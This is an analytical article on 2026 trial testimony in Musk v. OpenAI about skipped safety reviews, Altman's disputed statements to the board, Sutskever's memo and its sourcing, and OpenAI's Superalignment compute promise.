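Campbell described the early release in India to the jury on 7 May 2026. It ran through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. McCauley confirmed that Altman's failure to disclose the test was another reason for his firing. Neither woman gave a date for the test in the published testimony. It must have taken place before the firing in November 2023, and probably after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the directors in the summer of 2022.

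Their testimony concerns two separate failures. Microsoft released a model without the review both companies had agreed to, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about it. McCauley has first-hand knowledge of the second failure, at least in her own case, because she knew what Altman had told her. But Altman could only have withheld the information if he knew about the test, and her answer does not establish when he found out.

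Campbell's testimony supports the claim that Microsoft skipped the review, but it is unclear how she knew. She worked first on OpenAI's applied team and later on policy and preparation for AGI. None of these jobs would necessarily have involved her in Bing or the DSB, so she may have heard about the test from colleagues. An OpenAI lawyer asked her, "Do you have any idea how you ended up in this courtroom?" and withdrew the question when Musk's side objected. Lopatto, who was covering the trial for The Verge, thought the question was fair because Campbell had not been a director or an executive and had not witnessed any decision about Musk's donations. That is a reasonable objection to her relevance to Musk's legal claims, but it has little bearing on whether she was right about the test in India.

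Campbell worried more about the precedent than the model, and wanted the company to have "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably" as the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch. She did not describe the test as an emergency, which makes her more believable, because a witness trying to help Musk could easily have made it sound worse.

After the board fired Altman in 2023, she signed the letter calling for his return. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she told the jury she had feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety. The India test gives that fear some basis, since Microsoft had released the model early.

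The same article mixes up the India test and GPT-4 Turbo. According to the article, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed the legal department had said Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". In the deposition, the lawyer asked about them separately and mentioned the legal department only when asking about Turbo. Readers might conclude that Altman gave a false legal excuse for the India test, but nobody testified to that.

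There is good evidence that the directors objected to Altman's silence, but the test in India is poorly documented. No email, test plan or DSB record about it was published with the testimony. Such records could show whether anyone at OpenAI approved the test in advance, how many people used the model, and whether Microsoft thought a limited test counted as a release.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

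OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, 11 days before the board fired Altman. Altman allegedly said the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. This is the best supported of the three incidents, because the person he said it to testified about it.

In a recorded deposition played for jurors on 6 May 2026, a lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth when he made that statement to her. "No," she said. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found what she called "misalignment" between his account and Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

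Peters does not name the model, but the details match the lawyer's question to McCauley about GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley agreed that this was another reason for the firing and added that "we saw screenshots to that effect". She did not say what they showed. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the directors had asked Sutskever to collect screenshots to support his complaints about Altman, and he knew about the Turbo matter only second-hand. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that, by some accounts, Murati had passed him screenshots and records of text messages. McCauley's belief about Turbo therefore probably goes back to Murati, and the two should count as one source on what Altman said.

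The screenshots could be more useful than either woman's testimony. If they show Altman's message to Murati and Kwon's answer to her, a reader could compare the two men's words directly in records from the time.

Murati's "No" is strong evidence that what Altman told her did not match what Kwon told her, as she testified, because she knew both first-hand. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because she had no first-hand knowledge of what the legal department had said to him. He may have made up its opinion, misunderstood Kwon, or spoken to a different lawyer. The words "as you understand it" in the question allow for these possibilities, and "misalignment" is a milder description than lying. Peters' article opens by stating that Murati testified Altman "lied to her", which goes a little further than her answer.

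The rule may also have been unclear. GPT-4 Turbo was a version of a model OpenAI had already released, so a lawyer could reasonably have been unsure whether it needed a new review. That would explain why Altman raised the question, but would not excuse him for misreporting the answer. If he did so knowingly, he used the lawyers' authority to get a model past a safety check.

A specific reply from Altman or Kwon about Turbo is hard to find in coverage of the trial. Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner when they cross-examined Altman on 12 May, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman's general denials of dishonesty do not explain where he got his information about the legal department. Apart from Altman, Kwon is best placed to settle the question, because he knows what advice, if any, he gave Altman about Turbo.

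The allegation had already appeared in a recent New Yorker article about Altman before the jury heard it, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. The lawsuit added sworn testimony from a named witness who had been part of the conversation.

### How far to trust Murati

Murati has since founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she might gain if people distrusted Altman. Her behaviour in November 2023 is also hard to explain. Toner testified that conversations with Murati had been a significant factor in the decision to fire Altman, but that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team this. Murati was then the first person to sign the employees' letter threatening to quit. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realizing that her own choice would influence the outcome.

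This reflects badly on Murati's openness with her colleagues, but it does little to undermine what she said about Turbo. According to Khaleej Times, she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him. She would hardly have campaigned to bring him back if she had invented a story to get rid of him. Her complaint about him also predated the crisis. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she asked him to raise his concerns with her directly and to use official channels when he wanted changes.

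Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". Her main concern was that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The Turbo episode fits that description, but it also involved safety, because she could not rely on Altman's word about whether a model needed a safety review.

### Whether any of the models was dangerous

The testimony describes missed steps and disputed statements about procedure, but it does not show that GPT-4, its enhancements or GPT-4 Turbo were dangerous. Campbell thought the model in India posed no great risk, and Murati sent Turbo to the DSB. None of the published testimony identifies anyone harmed by these releases.

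Musk's lawyers alleged more than Murati, their own witness, had. On 7 May, the day after jurors watched her deposition, Molo questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. According to Local News Matters, Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The first claim conflicts with Murati's testimony, unless the review she arranged came after the release. Schizer had no knowledge of the facts and gave only his opinion on what they would mean if Molo proved them.

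The jury heard no expert judgement on OpenAI's reviews. Judge Gonzalez Rogers noted in her March 2026 order that Stuart Russell, the AI safety researcher who testified for Musk, had not offered any opinions on OpenAI's specific safety practices. In the same order, she excluded as hearsay a former OpenAI executive's social media posts of 17 May 2024 about his reasons for leaving. The date and description match Leike's posts about safety and "shiny products".

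Schizer made the best argument for taking the incidents seriously anyway. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. "What matters is the process issue," he told the jury. A company cannot know in advance which model will be dangerous, so it has to follow the procedure for every one. If people learn that they can skip a review when they are confident in a product, they will probably also skip it when they wrongly believe a dangerous product is safe.

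McCauley likewise said doubts were growing about the nonprofit board's oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". The directors had no independent way of testing a model, and she testified that they did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" in the information they received.

In OpenAI's defense, the company was growing quickly, the DSB was still working out its methods, and new procedures have gaps. It is also hard to judge from three incidents how often reviews went wrong without knowing how many went right. The check worked for Turbo because Murati doubted what she had heard and asked someone else. That is only partly reassuring, since it depended on one executive's suspicion, and she left OpenAI in 2024.

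### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI has answered claims that safety played a part in the firing by citing an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The company published a summary of the investigation on 8 March 2024, just over a week after Musk first sued. According to the summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, and his conduct did not require the board to remove him. OpenAI cited the review again when Toner gave her interview that May. According to Fortune, the company said the old board's decision was "not based on concerns regarding product safety or security".

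Read narrowly, the review's finding is compatible with McCauley's testimony. She said that the directors doubted what Altman told them, which counts as a loss of trust, but not that they thought GPT-4 was unsafe. The reasons the review ruled out did not include statements to the board or doubts about whether the company was following its own safety procedures.

The summary is misleading if it leaves readers thinking the firing had nothing to do with safety. Half of the incidents McCauley confirmed were about whether models had had safety reviews and whether Altman had been truthful or open about it. A director who cannot find out whether a product has passed its safety review has a safety concern, even if she has no evidence that the product is harmful. OpenAI's wording is accurate only if "product safety" means the risk from a particular model and excludes the system for checking models.

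Going further is difficult because OpenAI published only a summary and no written report from WilmerHale. Zilis, testifying for Musk, said her greatest concern was that the firm had not shared with the public what really happened. Her ties to Musk make her a partisan critic, but the public does have the conclusions without the evidence behind them.

Companies often keep such investigations confidential, partly because employees may speak more freely if they know their words will stay private. OpenAI had also just been sued, and the plaintiff could have used a detailed report against it. These reasons are weaker when a company uses the conclusions in public to answer a critic, as OpenAI did with Toner.

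Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep WilmerHale's review of the firing from the jury. He argued that it was hearsay, unduly prejudicial and subject to "selective privilege disclosures", meaning that OpenAI had revealed some parts of the lawyers' work and withheld others as confidential legal communications. She largely agreed. In her order of 25 March 2026, she let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but she barred defence witnesses from saying that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She wrote that going into the investigation's scope would require a "mini-trial on the investigation itself". She did not rule on whether WilmerHale had done its work well.

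Her order lists the documents at issue: the board resolutions that followed the review, the press release, emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. The absence of a WilmerHale report from the list fits the complaint that the firm never put its findings in a written report, but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI could have withheld a report as privileged. The exclusion kept a favourable conclusion from the jury, but it also spared OpenAI from having to explain how WilmerHale reached that conclusion, including whether the investigators had asked Kwon what he told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo.

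## Sutskever's memo and deposition: first-hand and second-hand knowledge

The screenshots about GPT-4 Turbo that McCauley remembered very probably came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the independent directors in the autumn of 2023. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. In October 2025 lawyers for Musk and for OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath about the memo, including how he knew what he had written. He had learned about most of the episodes they raised from Murati.

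### From a disappearing email to the witness stand

Sutskever was talking to the independent directors before he wrote the memo. He testified that they asked him to collect screenshots to support what he had told them, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He sent the memo to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". When Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate against Altman, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman and sent it to the board.

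Sutskever regretted what the firing had set off, but he did not take back his accusation against Altman. On 20 November 2023, three days after the firing, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he deeply regretted his role and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Because his memo was secret, a reader could reasonably have concluded that he no longer believed whatever he had held against Altman. At the trial, he said he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

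Reporters worked out part of the story without the memo. Fortune (2025) summarised press accounts in which several executives, including Murati and Sutskever, had questioned whether Altman was suited to his job, and cited an article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic. Keach Hagey's article in the Wall Street Journal followed in March 2025. Platformer ran an article about a new book, evidently Hagey's, under the headline *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*. These accounts were detailed, but readers could not tell which details came from documents and which from people's memories, or whose memories.

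On 1 October 2025 Molo showed Sutskever the memo as exhibit 19. The disappearing email had not destroyed every copy. Sutskever's side kept the marked copy, and under an agreement the others could hold theirs for only three days. His lawyers also classed the transcript as "attorneys' eyes only", the strictest level of confidentiality under the protective order, but by 2 November *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) was describing his testimony to the public. Sutskever's testimony about the memo and the passages that lawyers had read aloud became public at that point, but the memo itself did not.

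More of its contents came out through a leak. In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Farrow said they had reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos, obtained more than 200 pages of documents and interviewed more than 100 people. Farrow had been working on the story for a year and a half, so he must have started around the autumn of 2024, a year before the deposition, and not everything he found can have come from the lawsuit.

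The New Yorker put Sutskever's material at roughly seventy pages, while Sutskever confirmed that the memo about Altman was 52 pages long. The magazine may also have counted the memo about Brockman.

The New Yorker's article on the leaked memos revealed more of their contents than the deposition did, but readers relied on two reporters to choose the passages, and nobody could make Sutskever explain them. In the deposition, he had to answer questions under oath, first from a lawyer who wanted the memo to look convincing and then from one who wanted it to look weak. Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, got most of the answers about where Sutskever's information came from.

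Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026, about two and a half years after he sent the memo. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he confirmed preparing the memo at the board's request and that it described a "consistent pattern of lying". He also told the jury that Altman's conduct did not help OpenAI towards any "grand goal", including building AGI safely.

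The Reuters headline probably exaggerates the work behind the memo. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he had collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* also reports a year of thinking about the problem, not of gathering proof. Sutskever had therefore wanted Altman gone long before some of the events the memo describes, such as the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo in the autumn of 2023. He was gathering evidence for a conclusion he had already reached, and people who do that tend to check too little.

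### Where the contents came from

Sutskever told Molo that he had been "pretty careful" with the memo and had wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". In the same answer, he said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Eddy later took him through the document section by section, asking who had told him each thing and whether he had checked it.

| Episode in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Who else could have confirmed it |
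|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported the legal department's view on reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots | Jason Kwon |
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| Brockman had been "essentially fired" from Stripe | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei and Murati against each other | Murati | Daniela Amodei |
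| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Screenshots that included Murati's written review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between the two |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how he would run the company | His own experience, for what Altman told him | Jakub |

Lightcap was OpenAI's chief operating officer. Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Jakub is evidently Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

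Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon about these episodes, and had not asked Brockman about Stripe. When Eddy asked why not, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me," and then, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me."

The claim about Altman's time at Y Combinator passed through the most people before it reached the directors. Sutskever wrote that Altman had created chaos there, started many new projects and turned people against each other. Lightcap had said something to Murati, she had repeated it to Sutskever, and he gave it to the directors as an example of a pattern. It is unclear how Lightcap knew. The story was therefore at least third-hand, and a small change in any retelling could have turned a disagreement about Altman's workload into a dismissal for misconduct. The claim was also unusually persuasive, because it suggested that a previous employer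 had reached the same conclusion about him.

Sutskever's answers about GPT-4 Turbo were the most damaging to the memo. His heading for that section described Altman as "lying to Mira" about Kwon's opinion. Under questioning, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it."

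Murati later testified that she had sent the model through the review, so anyone who asked her in 2023 could have learned this. Sutskever did not know it, but his accusation could still be true, because Altman could have misreported Kwon's view whether or not a review followed. However, the directors were deciding whether a safety check had failed, and Sutskever could not have told them that it had worked.

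Eddy then asked whether Sutskever had since learned facts that changed his view. He said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". She pressed him on whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake. He declined to call it one, and said that such knowledge can be very useful but "is an invitation for further investigation".

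In these answers, Sutskever withdrew his claim to know certain things, but his opinion of Altman stayed the same. Some readers have treated the answers as a retraction, which overstates what he withdrew. Seven months later, he confirmed to the jury that he had accused Altman of lying.

In the memo, Sutskever suggested that readers talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. But he did not know whether any director had followed these suggestions, and did not recall discussing it with them. He may have expected the directors to check his evidence while they assumed he already had. The directors fired Altman without hearing his side, as Toner acknowledged, and so missed the last chance to catch a mistake.

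Altman's defenders can fairly use all this to criticize the directors' procedure. It is a weaker defense against the accusation of dishonesty, because the memo also included things Sutskever had experienced himself. He testified that Altman told him and Jakub different things about how the company would be run. Sutskever knew first-hand only what Altman had said to him, and presumably learned the rest from Jakub, but he did not need Murati for any of it. When Eddy asked whether he had perceived this as lying, Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questions were close to harassment, and the examination moved on before Sutskever answered.

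Another section concerned Dario Amodei, who had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those conditions. He again admitted that he did not know the conditions precisely, but he thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright. A manager's indecision can do real damage, but it isn't lying, and Sutskever listed this example under "Pitting People Against Each Other". The memo's opening sentence covers several kinds of conduct, and only some of the memo's examples involve lying.

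The screenshots are therefore best judged separately from the text around them. The memo had at least one genuine screenshot of a message between Altman and Brockman, which is a contemporaneous record. It is equally good evidence whether Murati or somebody else supplied it, although whoever chose it may have left out messages that put it in a better light. But Sutskever wrote his commentary to persuade three directors to act, sometimes years after the events, and it can be no more reliable than the people who informed him.

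### Two sentences from Keach Hagey's article

The deposition was also a rare chance to check journalism about OpenAI. Hagey's article described Sutskever's thoughts, but he testified that he never spoke to her for it and did not know who had. Eddy read him two of her sentences and asked whether they were true.

In one, Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been "waiting for a moment when the board dynamics would allow" Altman's replacement. Sutskever confirmed this and said he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors had then left in quick succession, for different reasons. He did not remember who they were, but they were very probably Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, who all left in 2023. He objected only to the word "planning", which was Eddy's and not Hagey's. He said he had not been planning to remove Altman before the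 departures because it was not feasible.

Hagey also wrote that the staff's reaction to the firing astounded Sutskever, because "He had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer." Sutskever said he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Even by his own account, he badly misjudged his colleagues, nearly all of whom soon demanded Altman's return. Reuters reported that he told the jury he had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's offer to take in Altman, Brockman and other employees.

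Hagey's sources were right about a calculation that Sutskever had shared with only a few people for months, but wrong, or at least exaggerating, about how he felt. This is roughly what one would expect from second-hand knowledge, since a confidant can repeat a plan fairly accurately but has to guess at an emotion. Sutskever's correction may not settle the question, though, because by 2025 it would have been embarrassing to admit that he had expected applause, and nobody can check whether he did. Two sentences are also too few to judge a whole article.

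The comparison between a well-sourced newspaper account and Sutskever's own memory is in the transcript, but the jury probably never heard it, because in March 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded McCauley's answers about Hagey's article and told the parties to treat similar disputes the same way. Lawyers could still ask Sutskever about the events themselves at trial, and he confirmed again that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year.

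### The proposed merger with Anthropic

The sharpest disagreement between two directors who voted for the firing, Sutskever and Toner, concerns the days after it. Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November 2023, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors on a call about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, which would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said a second call followed with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic.

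Sutskever was on that call. He recalled that the Anthropic side expressed excitement and also raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what those were. The discussions went on "extremely briefly" and came to nothing. He had been very unhappy about the idea. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and recalled Toner as the most supportive.

Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes Toner's response on social media after the transcript became public. She wrote that this part of his testimony was "false", that she was not the one who made the call with Anthropic happen, and that she disputed his recollection that the other directors had supported a merger.

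Sutskever and Toner both accept that the board spoke to Anthropic, and neither has claimed that the directors agreed to a merger. Sutskever told the lawyers that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Marketing AI Institute nevertheless wrote that he had identified Toner as suggesting the merger, which overstates what he said. Toner knows first-hand whether she arranged the call, so her denial deserves more weight than his guess. But she was not under oath when she posted it, and she did not say who had arranged the call.

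The directors' support for the idea is harder to settle, because Sutskever and Toner were both present. Toner's deposition helps a little, because she said there that a merger was worth considering, which is weaker than supporting it. Someone strongly against the idea might well hear a colleague's willingness to discuss it as enthusiasm. Sutskever's memory may also have become more definite over two years, though he was careful to say only that "none were unsupportive" when Eddy asked about all the directors. McCauley and D'Angelo could say what their views were, and an email arranging the call would show who arranged it.

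OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, used these questions to suggest that Toner had favoured a competitor. Eddy drew out that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and that Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, was connected with it too. But Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, and these connections do not show what she did that weekend. The merger idea also came up after the firing, when the directors faced losing most of OpenAI's staff, so it is poor evidence of why they had voted to remove Altman.

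Sutskever confirmed an uncomfortable story about Toner, whose remark he had heard himself. At a meeting, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He said he could imagine agreeing in some extreme case, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. The two directors had agreed that Altman had to go, but they differed on this principle. The difference fits the reason Sutskever later gave for wanting Altman back.

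### Sutskever's interests and the missing memo

At his deposition, Sutskever said that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that it had grown since he left in May 2024. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, told him not to give a figure. "I have to obey my attorney," he said. Musk's lawyers argued that the size of the stake might influence his testimony, and a judge rejected Sutskever's argument that the information was private, according to The Logic.

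Sutskever told the jury that his OpenAI stake had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He could have lost much of that if Musk, who wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, had won.

His lawyers' bills raised a similar concern. When Molo asked who was paying them, Agnolucci told Sutskever not to answer, then withdrew the objection. Sutskever said he had received no bills and thought OpenAI was "probably" paying, because he did not know who else it would be. Companies often cover former executives' legal costs in disputes about their old jobs, so the arrangement would be normal, but it would mean that the defendant was paying the lawyer who kept telling the witness not to answer. Sutskever said he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone at OpenAI and had last spoken to Altman around a year earlier.

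These interests make some of his testimony more believable and some of it less. His billions of dollars in OpenAI gave him a reason to go easy on Altman, its chief executive, but he confirmed under oath that he had accused Altman of lying and had wanted him dismissed. His admissions about second-hand knowledge helped OpenAI, so his stake is a reason to treat them with more caution. But they also made him look careless, and they agree with what he had already told Molo about the screenshots. He also has an interest on the other side because he runs Safe Superintelligence, an AI company that investors valued at $32 billion, as Calcalistech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit* reports.

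The memo about Brockman was missing. Sutskever testified that his own lawyers had a copy, but Agnolucci would not let him say what he had learned from them about who else had one. She said Musk's side had known about the memo and had never asked for it. Molo said the deposition could not end until he had seen it.

Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge, sided with Musk that month. He wrote that outsiders had known only that the memo was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had no reason to think a copy survived. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025), which quotes him, calls Brockman the memo's author, but Sutskever wrote it about Brockman. Sutskever offered to let Musk's lawyers review the memo under strict confidentiality. Hixson gave him until 5 November to hand it over and sit for the second deposition, unless a higher ruling paused the deadline.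 On 31 October Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order, noting that the board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman, according to MLex (2025).

The public still knows little about what Sutskever wrote in his memo about Brockman. That leaves a gap in the story of the firing, because the board removed Brockman as its chairman the same day it fired Altman. The Brockman memo might also contain unchecked second-hand claims, since in the Altman memo Sutskever repeated a claim about Brockman and Stripe that he got from Murati and didn't check.

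### How many sources remain

Reports of the trial can make the witnesses who called Altman dishonest seem more independent of one another than they were. Fortune (2024) quotes Toner as saying that "all four of us who fired him" had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. But Sutskever, one of the four, wrote the memo, and the other three received it. The memo is not a separate source on GPT-4 Turbo, because its account also rests on Murati.

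Murati and Sutskever were also less independent of each other than two witnesses usually are. Sutskever told the jury that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", and he said in his deposition that he had probably shown her the finished memo, though he could not be sure. Their conversations had probably influenced how each of them saw Altman. The conversations are hard to reconcile with Murati's later efforts to keep Altman in his job, but she may have discussed his removal without favouring it, and may have wanted him to change.

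Even so, counting Murati's material once does not reduce the case to her word. Three sources with experience of their own testified under oath:

- Murati dealt with Altman directly and said that he told different people opposite things.
- Sutskever heard from Altman one half of the conflicting promises to him and Jakub.
- The independent directors knew what Altman had and had not told them about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund, and McCauley knew that she had not called for Toner to go.

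The three directors' accounts are only partly independent of one another. The directors compared notes for weeks, though some of their complaints concerned different events. According to Click2Houston (2026), Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was when Sutskever came forward to confide his concerns. That explains when they began to consider firing Altman, but their memories of ChatGPT's launch do not depend on him, since they had lived through it a year earlier.

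Dario Amodei may be a further source. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that he compiled some of the memos behind the magazine's article, and quotes the article's description of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". He left OpenAI about three years before Sutskever wrote his memo, so what he saw there himself cannot have come from Murati's screenshots. But he runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, and no lawyer has questioned him about his notes in this case.

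The more general claims have more sources. At least three sources support the broad complaint that people who worked with Altman could not rely on what he told them, and Murati and Sutskever each said he gave different people different accounts. Most of the individual episodes in the memo have only one source, and the story about Y Combinator has no first-hand source.

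## Claims the case did not settle: secret breakthroughs, safety computing power and exit agreements

Sutskever was in a position to know about two other well-known claims. He was on the board in November 2023, when researchers reportedly wrote to it about a dangerous breakthrough. He also co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* contains about 30 of the more than 350 pages of his testimony, and no lawyer asks him about either subject in those pages.

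The case also added little to a third claim, that OpenAI threatened to take away departing employees' equity if they criticised the company. Leaked documents proved this claim in May 2024, before Musk filed his federal suit.

### The letter about Q*

Within two days of OpenAI's agreement to take Altman back, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the directors about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the letter and the discovery were key developments before Altman's firing. According to a summary by OODA Loop, a security news site, they also described the letter as one factor on a longer list of grievances, which included worry about selling new technology before understanding its consequences.

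Fortune (2023) reported that after Reuters contacted OpenAI, the company acknowledged in an internal email that it had a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". Some employees thought Q* might be a breakthrough toward AGI. It could reportedly do well on basic mathematics tests, which suggested an ability to reason that ChatGPT lacked. But the email confirmed only that the project existed. The Verge reported at the time that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the board had never received such a letter.

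Of the three claims, only the one about a secret breakthrough concerns what an unreleased system could do, so outsiders could not test it. In 2024, OpenAI released models trained to reason through mathematical problems, which makes it plausible that the researchers had seen real progress. The release does not show that anyone wrote to the board about that progress, or that the system was dangerous.

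The lawsuit could have settled whether the letter existed, because three of the four directors who fired Altman gave depositions that lawyers later used or quoted in public. Coverage of their testimony mentions no questions about Q* or the letter, but a lawyer may have asked, since only parts of the depositions are public. A different staff letter from November 2023, in which employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, became a trial exhibit.

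The directors' statements make it less likely that a breakthrough played a large part in the firing. None of the six incidents that McCauley confirmed involved a breakthrough. Toner told the jury that the pattern behind the decision concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune. WilmerHale's review also ruled out the pace of the company's work as a reason. Toner and the new board disagree about much of what happened that month, which makes their agreement on this point more credible. Their agreement is evidence against Reuters' description of the letter as a key development, but the researchers could still have sent a letter that the directors thought unimportant.

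### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

When Musk first sued, in February 2024, he went further than the Reuters report. *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Musk told the California state court that OpenAI had already built the world's first AGI, GPT-4. He added that Q* had an even stronger claim to being AGI.

The allegation had a legal purpose. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have let Musk argue that Microsoft had no right to use it and that OpenAI had given a private company the technology it was supposed to develop for everyone.

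OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's claims rested on "convoluted—often incoherent—factual premises". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI leadership rejects Elon Musk lawsuit* reported that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent employees a memo rejecting Musk's main claims one by one. Kwon denied that GPT-4 was AGI.

Musk withdrew the state suit before any judge ruled on the question. According to Fortune (2026), two claims against OpenAI survived from the 26 in his November 2024 complaint. Jurors could decide those claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, without knowing how capable GPT-4 was. They did see a March 2026 post in which Musk predicted that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI". The post suggests he no longer believed OpenAI had made it three years earlier, though he could have meant that Tesla would be the next to do so.

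Anyone could test Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI, because the model was on sale. It wrote fluently on almost any subject, but it made elementary errors and could not do most people's jobs from start to finish. Musk was therefore wrong by the usual definition of AGI, though no court has ruled on the claim.

### The promise of 20% to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and said it would give the work a share of its computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team was supposed to find a way to stop an AI much smarter than people from "going rogue", which the company said it could not yet do. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and told its roughly 25 members that they would move to other jobs in the company.

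*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published on 21 May 2024, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got its computing power from a budget that OpenAI reset each quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

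The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after Altman's firing, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One said the shortage had existed from the start. Leike complained publicly about computing power but gave no figures.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power, often on the company's oldest hardware, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of the magazine's investigation.

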